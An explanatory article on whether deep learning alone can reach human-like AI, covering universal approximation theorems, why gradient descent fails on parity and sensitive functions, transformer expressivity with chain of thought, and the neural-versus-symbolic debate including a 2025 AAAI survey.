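# Is deep learning enough? What neural networks can represent, what they learn from data, and the case for symbolic structure

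## What does it mean to ask whether deep learning is enough?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programmers train a neural network on examples instead of writing the rules themselves. A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, and training tunes those numbers until the formula gives good answers. Deep learning is used for image recognition and for the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Symbolic AI, the older approach, uses explicit symbols and rules for combining them, as algebra and programming languages do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI* that researchers had argued over the two approaches for nearly 70 years.

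The current dispute is about brute-force deep learning, which means training large, general-purpose networks with ever more data and computing power, and with little knowledge built in by hand. Some researchers expect this to be enough to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can reason and apply its knowledge to new situations as well as people can. Others think something is missing, but they disagree about what.

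### A network that picks the larger number

A very small network has all the parts that matter here. Suppose its task is to take two positive numbers, a and b, and output the larger. It has two intermediate units. Each unit multiplies the inputs by fixed numbers, the weights, and adds up the results. If the sum is positive the unit passes it on, and otherwise it passes on zero. The output is a weighted sum of the two units. One good choice of weights gives

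output = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b)

For the pair (9, 4), the units produce 5 and 4, and for (4, 9) they produce 0 and 9. Both add up to 9. The network computes the larger number exactly for every pair of positive numbers. A large language model has billions of weights of the same kind, in a more elaborate layout.

Engineers set the weights with gradient descent rather than by hand. It repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error. Suppose every weight in the small network is already right except the one that carries the first unit to the output, which is 0.5 instead of 1. On the pair (9, 4) the output is 0.5 × 5 + 4 = 6.5, a miss of 2.5. The squared error is 6.25, and its slope with respect to that weight is 2 × (6.5 − 9) × 5 = −25. The slope is negative, so raising the weight lowers the error. Raising it by 0.01 × 25 = 0.25 brings the weight to 0.75 and the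 output to 7.75, which halves the miss. Real training adjusts all the weights at once, over many examples.

The training distribution is the source of those examples and how often it produces each kind. Generalisation is correct performance on examples outside the training set, and researchers usually measure it on new examples from the same source.

Suppose the first number happens to be the larger in every training pair. The weights above get all of these pairs right, but so do weights that make the network copy the first number and ignore the second. Both settings have zero error, so gradient descent does not move away from either, and which one it reaches depends on details such as the starting weights. Both also get new pairs from the same source right, so by the usual measure both generalise perfectly. But when (9, 4) is changed to (4, 9), the copying network outputs 4. Copying is a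 shortcut, a learned rule that gives right answers on the training distribution but is not the intended rule.

### The argument in three steps

The case for brute-force deep learning has roughly this shape:

1. Representation: some network computes the function that the task needs, or comes very close to it.
2. Training: gradient descent on enough data finds such a network.
3. Robustness: the network that training finds keeps the same answer when the input changes in ways that should not matter, and changes its answer when it should.

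By the universal approximation theorem, for any continuous function on a bounded domain, some network of a given kind approximates it as closely as we like. The theorem establishes that such a network exists, but it involves no data or training procedure, so we can't use it to predict which network training will produce. For example, the two-unit network can compute the larger of two numbers, but after training on lopsided pairs it may still just copy one of them.

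More data of the same kind would not help, because the copying network would still have zero error on a million more pairs with the larger number first. The training data would need some pairs with the larger number second, and someone would have to know to include them or happen to have them already.

A network can be trained successfully without being robust. Training succeeds, in the ordinary sense, when the learned function g has a small average error relative to the intended function f over inputs from the training distribution. Robustness requires g to agree with f on each input close to a familiar one, or on each harmless rewording of a familiar question. The average error can be small even when g is badly wrong on inputs that rarely or never occur in the training distribution. For example, if one pair in 10,000 had the larger number second, the copying network would still score 99.99%.

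Similar failures do occur in large systems. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes image models that misclassify pictures after small, deliberate changes. It also describes language models that fail on certain prompts. Engineers patch these prompts one at a time, but small changes to the patched prompts bring the failures back. How common such failures are, and whether they diminish as models grow, are empirical questions. The claims about training and robustness could still be true, but each needs its own evidence, which a theorem about representation cannot provide.

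### What "enough" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from people using the word "enough" for different things.

"Enough" can refer to what neural networks are able to represent. There is near agreement that deep learning is enough in this sense. Even Marcus, its best-known critic, points out that engineers could in principle wire up networks that directly implement logic, as Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts recognised in 1943.

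"Enough" can mean that a neural network could learn the task with an amount of data and computing power that someone could realistically obtain. Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher who trains robots, gives an example in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a feature that first appeared in *Nature* in November 2025. The task is to answer questions about objects in a scene, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. By Mao's account, a purely neural system needs 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy. A system that recognises the objects with a network and then reasons about them with a symbolic algorithm needs a tenth as many, and still reaches 92% with a hundredth. The purely neural system is therefore enough if 700,000 examples are available, but they probably aren't for a household robot that meets a new kind of object every day.

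"Enough" can also mean reliable on every input that matters. This is the most demanding sense, and how reliable a system must be depends on its use. A film recommender can acceptably be wrong one time in fifty, but a program that checks the design of a computer chip cannot. In its report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a scientific society, says that sound formal reasoning guarantees that new conclusions are correct, while conclusions reached without it are "merely plausible". It puts the reasoning of large language models in the second group. A system could be able to represent the right function and learn it with practical resources, yet still not be reliable enough.

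### Where the symbols sit

"Symbolic structure" means discrete symbols, variables that can stand for anything, and explicit rules for combining them. It can be put in several places, and whether deep learning is enough depends a good deal on which one a critic has in mind.

Symbol manipulation might arise inside the weights through training alone. The good solution to the larger-number task is a modest example. It treats a and b as slots that any positive numbers can fill, and gradient descent can find it without help if the pairs are varied. Marcus allows that networks might in principle learn to manipulate symbols. In 2022 he judged that current ones did not do so reliably, and he put them in a class of systems that fail to acquire the full machinery even when adequate training might be available. He also insists that a network that did learn it would still be a hybrid, a "learned hybrid"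 instead of an innate one. By that definition, Marcus would be right that hybrids were the answer even if brute-force deep learning succeeded completely, so the definition is less useful than it looks.

Designers can also put structure into the architecture or the training objective before learning starts. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image, which is a built-in constraint but not a symbolic one. Logic tensor networks give logical statements a degree of truth between 0 and 1, so that a set of symbolic rules can guide a network's training.

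Finally, the symbols can stay outside the network, in a tool. In the Program-Aided Language approach, a language model turns a question into Python code, a Python interpreter runs the code, and the model puts the result back into ordinary language. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, count the code interpreters attached to chatbots as neurosymbolic, though they concede in a footnote that it is debatable whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a logic solver.

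Some of the disagreement is plainly about labels. When a network uses outside tools, both camps can claim the success, because the network learned when to call the interpreter and what to write, and the interpreter did the exact computation. The same problem arose earlier with game-playing programs. The *Nature* feature classes the tree of allowable moves in the chess program Stockfish as symbolic, while the most influential essay on the other side treats searching such trees as a prime example of a general method that scales.

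### The main positions

That essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), is by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. It argues that over 70 years "general methods that leverage computation" have won by a large margin. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of chess. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton attributes this pattern to the falling cost of computation. He argues that built-in knowledge helps for the length of a research project, but progress then levels off and a method that can use more computation overtakes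 it.

The essay generalizes from a handful of fields, and its lesson could fail in the next one. It argues for search and learning in general and does not mention language models. Many people have since read it as an argument for making language models bigger, but Sutton does not. He told *Nature* in 2025 that the lesson still holds and that adding a more manually crafted symbolic element "is probably a mistake". But in a July 2026 speech, reported in Chinese by 金 (2026) in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*, he argued that language models mostly pass on human knowledge, lack goals and rewards by which to judge their own actions, and cannot discover new knowledge. The last claim fits poorly with the mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026. The others follow quite naturally from the essay, since human text is human knowledge too. Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a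 quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, and has started a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience.

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, wants to keep neural networks but change the design around them. When he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the news agency AFP that "we are not going to get to human-level AI" just by scaling up language models, as Fortune (2025) reported. The architecture he proposed in 2022 has six modules. Most are trainable, but one is hard-wired and computes the agent's momentary "discomfort". LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning, yet in an essay with the philosopher Jacob Browning he wrote that everyone in deep learning agrees that symbol manipulation is necessary for human-like AI. The two remarks are consistent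 if he expects networks to learn symbol manipulation and objects only to engineers adding it by hand, which is roughly the position the essay takes.

Marcus and the computer scientist Vaishak Belle want systems that deliberately combine neural networks with symbolic methods, for reasons of reasoning ability, guarantees and behaviour outside the training distribution. Their 2026 paper describes this neurosymbolic approach as probably necessary for progress, but not sufficient or a "magic bullet". Many working researchers are less attached to either side. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling told *Nature* that the argument is a distraction: "I'll do anything that makes my robots better."

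### What AI researchers said in 2025

The most-quoted measure of opinion is a survey that the AAAI ran for its report on the future of AI research. A panel of 24 researchers wrote the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) announced it on 7 March 2025. Of the survey's 475 respondents, two thirds gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students.

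Three results bear on the question, and news coverage has tended to blur them together.

| What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether neural networks alone are enough for AGI | 84% said they are not |
| Whether "scaling up current AI approaches" will yield AGI | 76% said "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
| The minimum percentage of symbolic AI techniques required for human-level reasoning | 61.8% said at least 50%; 38.2% said 25% or less |

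The 84% figure is the most relevant to the subject, but most sources cite it secondhand. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) repeats it, and *Skepticism of the LLM Only Path* traces it to a *Nature* news story of 4 March 2025. The 76% figure appears in The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, among other places. That question covered all current approaches, so a respondent who wanted a new kind of neural network could have given the same answer as one who wanted logic.

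The symbolic-share result comes from the AAAI report and is weaker than it sounds. Only slightly more than 55% of respondents, about 260 people, answered the questions on reasoning, and 79% of those said that reasoning was relevant to their own research. If the 61.8% refers to those 260 people, it amounts to about 160. It is also hard to say what they were estimating, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a language model with a Python interpreter is 5% symbolic or 50%. When the AAAI asked which properties a process must have to count as reasoning, only 37.4% chose guaranteed correctness and 23.7% the use of a formal system and solver. Evidently, many of the people who wanted a large symbolic share did not want it for the sake of guarantees.

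The survey records expert opinion in early 2025, before the results of 2026. At the time, according to the AAAI, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic correctly answered fewer than half the questions on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Since then, four researchers at the University of California San Diego, from philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science, have argued in an invited comment in *Nature* that machines with general intelligence already exist, as Erika Johnson reported for the university.

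## What does universal approximation guarantee?

The universal approximation theorem is the main support for the claim that neural networks can represent whatever a task needs. In its classic form it concerns networks with one hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between input and output, like the two-unit network that picks the larger number. Such a network computes

g(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + a_N σ(w_N·x + b_N)

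Here x is a list of d input numbers and N is the number of units. The w's are the weights into each unit, the a's are the weights out of each unit, and each b is a bias that shifts the point where a unit responds. The activation function σ is the fixed curve that every unit applies to its sum.

Cybenko (1989) proved in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* that such sums can approximate any continuous function on a cube. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White published a closely related theorem the same year. In its modern form, the theorem covers any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance ε > 0. If σ is suitable, there is a number of units N and a choice of weights for which |g(x) − f(x)| < ε at every point x of the region.

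Each condition matters:

- **A continuous target.** If σ is continuous then so is the network, and it cannot follow a sudden jump exactly. This costs less than it seems to. Sutherland (2025), in *Universal Approximation*, considers a classifier that should output 0 for negative numbers and 1 for positive ones. A steep continuous ramp can go wrong only on the ramp itself, and the chance that an input lands there shrinks to zero as the ramp narrows.
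- **A bounded domain.** The units in the larger-number network are ReLU units, which replace negative sums with zero. With one input, a finite number of them gives a graph made of finitely many straight pieces, so far enough out the graph is a single straight line, and it cannot stay close to x² or to a wave that continues forever.
- **A suitable activation function.** Cybenko used S-shaped curves that rise from 0 to 1. Moshe Leshno and colleagues later found the exact condition, which Li and Kutyniok, in *Expressivity of deep neural networks*, state as follows: for any reasonably well-behaved σ, the theorem holds if and only if σ is not a polynomial.
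- **Enough units.** N depends on both f and ε. No single N works for every target.

σ must not be a polynomial. If it were a cubic, for example, every sum of units would be at most a cubic, however many units there were. When σ is smooth and not a polynomial, one proof of universality combines units to approximate polynomials. If two units differ only in their input weights, by a tiny amount h, then their difference divided by h is close to x times the slope of σ. For small input weights that slope is nearly constant, so the result is close to a constant times x. Further differences of this kind produce x², x³ and every higher power. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on an interval, so these networks can too.

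### A proof with a staircase

Sutherland gives an even simpler argument for functions of one input. It uses step units, which output 1 when the input has reached a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose f is defined between 0 and 1 and changes by at most M per unit of input, so that |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ M|x − x′|. The first threshold is at 0 and the rest follow at intervals of ε/M, which takes M/ε units, rounded up.

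The first unit has output weight f(0), and each later unit has a weight equal to the change in f since the previous threshold. For any input x, the units whose thresholds x has reached are on, and their weights add up to the value of f at the last of those thresholds. Since x is at most ε/M beyond that threshold, f can change by at most M × ε/M = ε over that distance. So the network is within ε of f everywhere.

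For f(x) = x², M is 2, and with a generous ε of 0.5, four units are enough. Their thresholds are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and their output weights are 0, 0.0625, 0.1875 and 0.3125. At x = 0.7 the first three units are on and the output is 0.25. The true value is 0.49, so the error is 0.24. With M = 10 and ε = 0.01, the same construction needs 1,000 units.

An S-shaped unit with a very large input weight is almost a step unit, so the argument also applies to Cybenko's networks. *A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, a chapter of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, builds its steps with input weights of about 1,000. It also describes the network as essentially a lookup table. The 1,000-unit network stores 1,000 values of f, and no part of it corresponds to a formula for f.

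### Why the count explodes with dimension

With two inputs, the staircase becomes a floor of square tiles with sides of length ε/M, each at its own height. With d inputs, the tiles are d-dimensional boxes. M now bounds the change in f divided by the largest change in any one input. *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (Mhaskar, Tsoukanis and Jagtap, 2026) shows how two hidden layers of step units can detect a box. In the first layer, 2d units compare each input with the box's lower and upper edges. A unit in the second layer turns on only if every input lies between its two edges, and its output weight is the value of f at some point in the box.

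There are (M/ε)^d boxes. With M = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is 1,000 boxes for one input, a million for two and a billion for three. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs. Even if we cut each pixel's range into only two slices, there are 2^784 boxes, or about 10^236.

Sutherland points out that no construction can avoid exponential size for arbitrary continuous functions, and Mhaskar and colleagues attribute this to the targets rather than to neural networks. Suppose we know only that f has derivatives up to order r and that they stay within some bound. Then any method that sets its parameters from values of f, in a way that varies continuously with those values, needs at least on the order of (1/ε)^(d/r) values. This applies to polynomials as well as networks. Avoiding it requires assuming more about the target. Two well-studied assumptions are that the target is smooth and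 that it is built from simpler functions.

The formula already accounts for smoothness, because r is in the denominator of the exponent. For ten inputs and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, it gives 10^20 values if the function has one derivative and 10,000 if it has five.

Using a different measure of smoothness, Andrew Barron proved in 1993 that the error can fall at the same rate in any dimension. We can write a typical function as a sum of waves, and C is the total strength of those waves, with each one weighted by its frequency, so a function with a lot of rapid oscillation has a large C. Barron showed that N units can bring the root-mean-square error down to roughly C/√N. The proof treats the function as an average over an infinite population of units and draws N of them at random. As in an opinion poll, the sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. If C is 10, about a million units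 are enough for an error of 0.01, whether the function has ten inputs or ten thousand.

The essay *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* points out that C can itself grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Mhaskar and colleagues add that the random-draw argument shows only that a good set of units exists, not how to find one from values of f. They consider it misleading to say that such theorems overcome the problem of dimension. Their objection is fair for learning but has less force for representation, which requires only that a good set of units exists.

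For some target functions, adding layers greatly reduces the number of units needed. For example, three ReLU units can compute the function h that rises linearly from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls linearly back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. Feeding h's output back into h doubles the number of peaks, so applying h k times gives a sawtooth with 2^k straight pieces and takes about 3k units. A network with one hidden layer gains at most one new piece per unit, so for k = 20 it needs about a million units, while the deep network needs about 60.

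Li and Kutyniok show that subtracting sawtooths of shrinking height from the straight line x approximates x², with an error that falls by a factor of four with each sawtooth. Ten sawtooths bring the error below one in a million. Multiplication follows, because xy = ½(x + y)² − ½x² − ½y², and from multiplication we get every polynomial. But depth does not remove the exponential growth for smooth functions in general. The results in which depth gives an exponential saving concern specially chosen targets, and *Approximation is expensive* notes that networks do not learn some of these in practice.

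Compositional structure is probably the more realistic of the two assumptions about the target. It means that the target combines simpler functions, each with only a few inputs. Mhaskar and colleagues give an example with five inputs, built from seven smaller functions that feed into one another, five with two inputs and two with three. If each function changes at a limited rate and ε = 0.01, the box count with M = 1 is 100^5, or ten billion, for a general function of five inputs, but only about two million for the seven small functions combined (5 × 100² + 2 × 100³). A deep network can take advantage of this if its layout follows the structure of the target.

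Computer programs are compositional in this way. Sutherland cites a classical result that if a program can compute a yes-or-no function of a string of bits in at most T steps, some network with on the order of T² units computes it exactly. For example, a table of all sums of two 20-digit numbers would be too large to store, but a short program can add any two of them digit by digit, carrying where needed. This result is more useful than universal approximation for judging whether deep learning is enough, because it guarantees a network of feasible size for any task that has a fast program.

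### What the theorem leaves out

Universal approximation gives no useful bound on the size of the network, as the box count shows. It also gives no way to find the weights. The staircase recipe needs the value of f at every threshold, but training has only a sample of examples. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find a good network from that sample.

The theorem also doesn't cover inputs outside the chosen region. A network that approximates x² between 0 and 1 with a fine staircase outputs about 1 for every larger input, including x = 2, where x² is 4. Another network could match x² equally well between 0 and 1 but output a million at x = 2.

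Inside the region, though, the theorem promises more than people usually notice. If f changes by at most M per unit of input and g is within ε of f everywhere, then

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ M|x − x′| + 2ε

so a tiny change to the input cannot change the output by much. A robust network therefore exists whenever the intended function is itself stable. Training, which lowers only the average error, can still miss it.

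Universality also doesn't distinguish neural networks from much simpler methods that have it, such as polynomials and lookup tables with fine enough cells. Sutherland observes that people rarely say "decision trees can do anything", although it is just as true. (A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input.) Nobody expects a giant lookup table to become a general intelligence, so universality cannot be the reason that deep learning works. *Approximation is expensive* suggests that the reason is how well networks match real-world targets, which tend to be smooth and to break down into sequential subtasks. That is plausible, but a theorem about all continuous functions cannot establish what real-world targets are like.

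### Transformers, trained and untrained

Large language models are transformers, networks built around attention. For each position in the input, an attention layer computes a weighted average of information from all positions, with larger weights for those that match it better. Chulhee Yun and colleagues proved the first universal approximation theorem for transformers in 2020, and several more have followed.

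*Universal Approximation Theorem for a Single-Layer Transformer* (Gumaan, 2025) states that one attention layer plus a feed-forward network can approximate any continuous function on sequences of a fixed length, but its proof does not establish this. The proof divides the inputs into small regions and assumes that a single flat boundary can separate each region from all the others. That is false for a region surrounded by others. For example, no straight line separates the central square of a three-by-three grid from the squares around it.

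*Transformers Meet In-Context Learning* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) constructs a transformer that can approximate, with the same weights, every function in a class whose members have limited oscillation in roughly Barron's sense. The prompt contains N noisy examples of an unknown function from the class, followed by a new input, and the transformer predicts the output. Its layers carry out a form of regression on the examples, using a fixed set of features that suits every function in the class. One part of the average squared error falls like 1/√N, and the rest shrinks as the designer enlarges the network in the right proportions. But the researchers choose the weights, so the theorem shows that such a transformer exists, not that training produces one.

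Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove a universal approximation result for a network that is never trained. The network has a single attention layer, and all of its weights are random and fixed. With probability 1, it can approximate any function from a broad class if it receives the right soft prompt, which is a list of vectors of real numbers that goes directly into the network in place of words.

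The proof rests on a similarity between attention and an old statistical method, kernel regression. To estimate f(x), kernel regression averages the known values y₁, …, y_n at sample points x₁, …, x_n and gives more weight to nearby points:

estimate = Σ exp(−|x − x_i|²/2h²) y_i / Σ exp(−|x − x_i|²/2h²)

The number h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Attention has the same form, with a match score in place of the exponent and a value read from each prompt vector in place of y_i. So Hsu and Lai solve for the prompt vector that produces the right score and value for each sample. For an input of d numbers, each prompt vector must satisfy d + 2 linear equations, which almost surely have a solution if the weights are random and the vectors are long enough. The input also attends to itself, which would distort the average, so the construction raises the scores of all the prompt vectors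 until the input's own contribution is negligible.

The theorem covers functions that change at a limited rate on a bounded, smooth surface. If a function changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance and the surface has dimension k, the average squared error falls roughly like n^(−2/(2 + k)), where n is the number of prompt vectors. Halving the error takes four times as many vectors on a two-dimensional surface and 64 times as many on a ten-dimensional one, so higher dimensions require a longer prompt rather than a larger network.

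Hsu and Lai describe pretraining as optional only in terms of approximation theory. The prompt vectors need not correspond to any words, and building them requires knowing both the network's weights and a sample of the function's values. The random network contains no information about the function. Each prompt vector carries one sample, and the network averages them. If a network that has learned nothing can be universal, universality is not evidence that a network has learned anything or could learn anything.

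One of their experiments also shows that training can fail to find a good prompt even when one can be calculated. On a test function defined on a sphere, the calculated prompts performed almost exactly as well as kernel regression. When the researchers instead used gradient-based training to find a prompt for the fully random network, it learned nothing meaningful. They attributed this to the scale of the random weights, which made the scores too large for training to work.

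### From bounded inputs to algorithms

Every theorem so far about approximating a function concerns inputs of limited size. In principle that covers a great deal. Sutherland notes that some network approximates how a very smart person would reply to any text of up to 128,000 bytes, as does some enormous decision tree. But an algorithm is a single finite procedure that works for inputs of any length. The schoolbook method of addition handles 10-digit and 10,000-digit numbers alike. Universal approximation offers one network for 10-digit sums and another for 11-digit sums, and does not promise a single network for all of them. (Whether a network trained on short sums can do longer ones is the problem of length generalisation.)

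A transformer can apply the same weights to inputs of different lengths, so it could in principle run such a procedure. The obstacle is that its depth is fixed, so every input, however long, passes through the same number of layers before the transformer produces the next word. Suppose five differently coloured cups stand in a row, the input lists n rearrangements of them, and the task is to give the final order. The obvious method applies the rearrangements one at a time, which takes n steps. Combining them in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, takes only about log₂ n rounds, but even that number eventually exceeds the fixed number of layers as n grows.

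*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) makes this limit precise for transformers with a fixed number of layers and about log n bits of numerical precision. A circuit of step-like units can compute anything that such a transformer computes in one pass, using a fixed number of layers and a size that grows only polynomially with n. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, circuits of this kind cannot solve the cup problem for every n, so neither can these transformers in a single pass.

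Chain of thought, in which the model writes intermediate steps before its answer, removes that restriction. The model can write down the order of the cups after each rearrangement, so each step only has to apply the next rearrangement to the latest order, which is a small, fixed amount of work. The number of sequential steps now depends on how much text the model writes rather than on its number of layers. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the number of written steps may grow polynomially with the input, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. If the number grows only logarithmically, the gain is slight. Like the earlier results, these show what some setting of the weights can do.

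Other proofs go further and show that some neural networks are Turing-complete, meaning they can run any program that any computer could run, given unlimited time and memory. *Approximation is expensive* cites Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag's 1994 proof for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry an internal state forward, and a 2019 proof for transformers by Jorge Pérez and colleagues. Both proofs rely on strong assumptions.

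The most important assumption is unlimited precision. The recurrent construction has a fixed number of units, so it stores its unlimited memory in the digits of a number. For example, a state of 0.313 stands for the list 3, 1, 3. Dividing by 10 and adding 0.1 gives 0.1313, which puts a 1 at the front of the list, and the reverse operation removes it. With exact arithmetic the list can grow forever, but a standard 32-bit number holds about seven decimal digits, so on real hardware this memory would be full after about seven symbols. The transformer proof also assumes exact arithmetic, along with an unlimited number of output steps and "hard" attention, which picks out the best-matching position instead of averaging over many.

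Chain of thought makes the first assumption much less important, because the written text can serve as the memory and the internal numbers need only enough precision to find the right place in it. The remaining limit is the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take into account at once. A transformer with a fixed window and no other storage has finite memory, so it is not Turing-complete. The same is true of a laptop, and for both the practical question is whether the memory is large enough for the task.

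## Can training find a function that the network can represent?

Brute-force deep learning needs gradient descent to find a good network, given enough data. No learning method can guarantee this without some assumption about the target function. Suppose each of the eight three-bit strings has a label, 0 or 1, and a learner has seen seven of the labels. Two complete labellings fit what it has seen, one with a 0 for the last string and one with a 1. If all 256 possible labellings were equally likely at the start, these two are still equally likely, and no method can predict the eighth label better than a coin toss.

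The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this example. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all yes-or-no classification problems, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) recount in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. The result assumes that all labellings are equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) objects to this assumption because it implies that training data provide no evidence about unseen examples.

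Real problems have much more structure than random labellings. Almost all random labellings are patternless, so the shortest description of one is roughly the list of its labels. Only about one in 500 million can be shortened by 30 bits. Goldblum and colleagues used neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets far more than that. They also found that networks are biased towards simple patterns. GPT-3 gave much higher probability to number sequences that came from short formulas, and even untrained language models with random weights had a similar bias. So a general-purpose learner is possible for the problems people care about, provided that its biases suit them. But gradient descent can fail to learn even a target that is very simple to describe.

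### Parity on a hidden subset

The standard example is parity. The input is a string of n bits, and the task is to tell whether a secret set of positions contains an odd number of ones. If the input is 1011 and the secret positions are 1, 3 and 4, they contain three ones, so the answer is "odd".

A small network can represent this. It adds up the bits in the chosen positions and passes the total through a zigzag that is high at odd numbers and low at even ones, which takes about one ReLU unit per bend. Slightly more than n random examples are also usually enough to determine the subset. Each example gives a linear equation (in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0) about which positions count, and a computer can solve these equations almost instantly.

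Gradient descent can fail to find a function that the network can represent. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) describes experiments on networks with 10n hidden units, more than enough to represent every parity on n bits. Accuracy fell as n grew, and at around 30 bits the trained networks did no better than guessing.

The reason is that the gradient is almost the same whichever subset is right. Let h(x) be +1 or −1 according to the correct answer, and let s(x) be the rate at which the network's output changes with its weights. With squared error, the gradient depends on the target only through the average of h(x)s(x), the correlation between the two. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they have zero correlation with each other, like perpendicular axes. There are 2ⁿ of these axes. By Pythagoras' theorem, the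 squared correlations of s with all of them add up to at most G², the average squared size of s. Averaged over the possible subsets,

squared signal about the right subset ≤ G²/2ⁿ

For n = 30 there are about a billion subsets, so the informative part of the gradient is typically less than G/30,000. A gradient estimated from B random examples has a sampling error of around G/√B, so it would take about a billion examples to distinguish the signal from the error at a single training step. The bound holds for every architecture, including deeper or wider networks. This problem is different from the familiar one of training getting stuck in a poor local minimum.

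Training can still learn the parity when the hidden subset is small. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture that ordinary fully connected networks need on the order of n^(k−1) steps when the parity depends on k of the n bits. With 30 bits, that is 900 steps for k = 3 but about 20 trillion for k = 10. The negative result also assumes that training uses averaged or slightly inexact gradients. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that gradient descent with very small batches can learn parities in polynomial time from a specially constructed starting network. That network does not depend on the hidden subset, but it is far from the random starting weights that engineers normally use.

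### Why transformers struggle with sensitive functions

When parity covers every bit, there is no hidden subset to find, and recurrent networks learn it easily. Transformers still have trouble. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains this through average sensitivity, which is the number of single-bit flips that change the answer, averaged over all inputs. For parity on n bits it is n, because every flip changes the answer. For majority (whether more than half of the bits are ones) it is on the order of √n, and for the function that returns the first bit it is 1.

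An attention layer that averages over n positions typically shifts by only about 1/n when one bit changes. Parity flips whenever one bit changes, so later parts of the network have to magnify that shift. Layer normalisation can do this because it rescales a layer's values to a standard spread, which greatly magnifies their differences when they are close together. But it also magnifies the effect of small changes to the weights. Hahn and Rofin prove that, on sufficiently long inputs, even a tiny random change to the weights of a transformer that computes parity will on average alter its output substantially. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed by hand a set of weights that computes parity, but such weights sit in a very narrow, steep dip in the error, which gradient descent is unlikely to find.

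Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits. For parity, the solutions became steadily more fragile as the inputs grew longer. The solutions for majority and the first-bit function were orders of magnitude less fragile, and their fragility hardly increased with input length. In another experiment, they trained transformers on random functions of 10 bits, using between 128 and 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs. The functions that the transformers learned were less sensitive than the true ones.

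The proof describes the shape of the error surface for very long inputs, not the path training takes across it. A preference for insensitive functions can be useful, since changing one word of a news article rarely changes its topic. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) reports that Vasudeva and colleagues found that lower sensitivity goes with better robustness on functions that are not simply yes-or-no. In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) derived a bound on the error for targets that combine several parities. Its main term grows with the number of parities and with the cube of the number of bits in each. The bound assumes an idealised training method that finds flat solutions with small weights, but the trend matches their experiments, in which they could get training to converge with at most five bits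 per parity.

### What intermediate steps change

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found that extra labels can make training succeed where it would otherwise fail. Each of their examples was a set of small images, each containing a line that sloped up or down. The label was the parity of the slopes. Networks trained on this label alone succeeded with one or two images per example but failed completely with three. When the training data also included the slope of each line, the networks learned quickly.

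Chain-of-thought data do the same for text. For the input 1011, with every position counting, the data can show the running parity after each bit:

| Next bit | Parity before | Parity after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The written steps are 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last 1 means the answer is "odd". Each step depends on only two bits, the previous parity and the next input bit. If the subset is hidden, the steps skip the positions that don't count. The learner then only has to find which input bit each step uses, so with 30 bits there are 30 candidates per step instead of a billion subsets.

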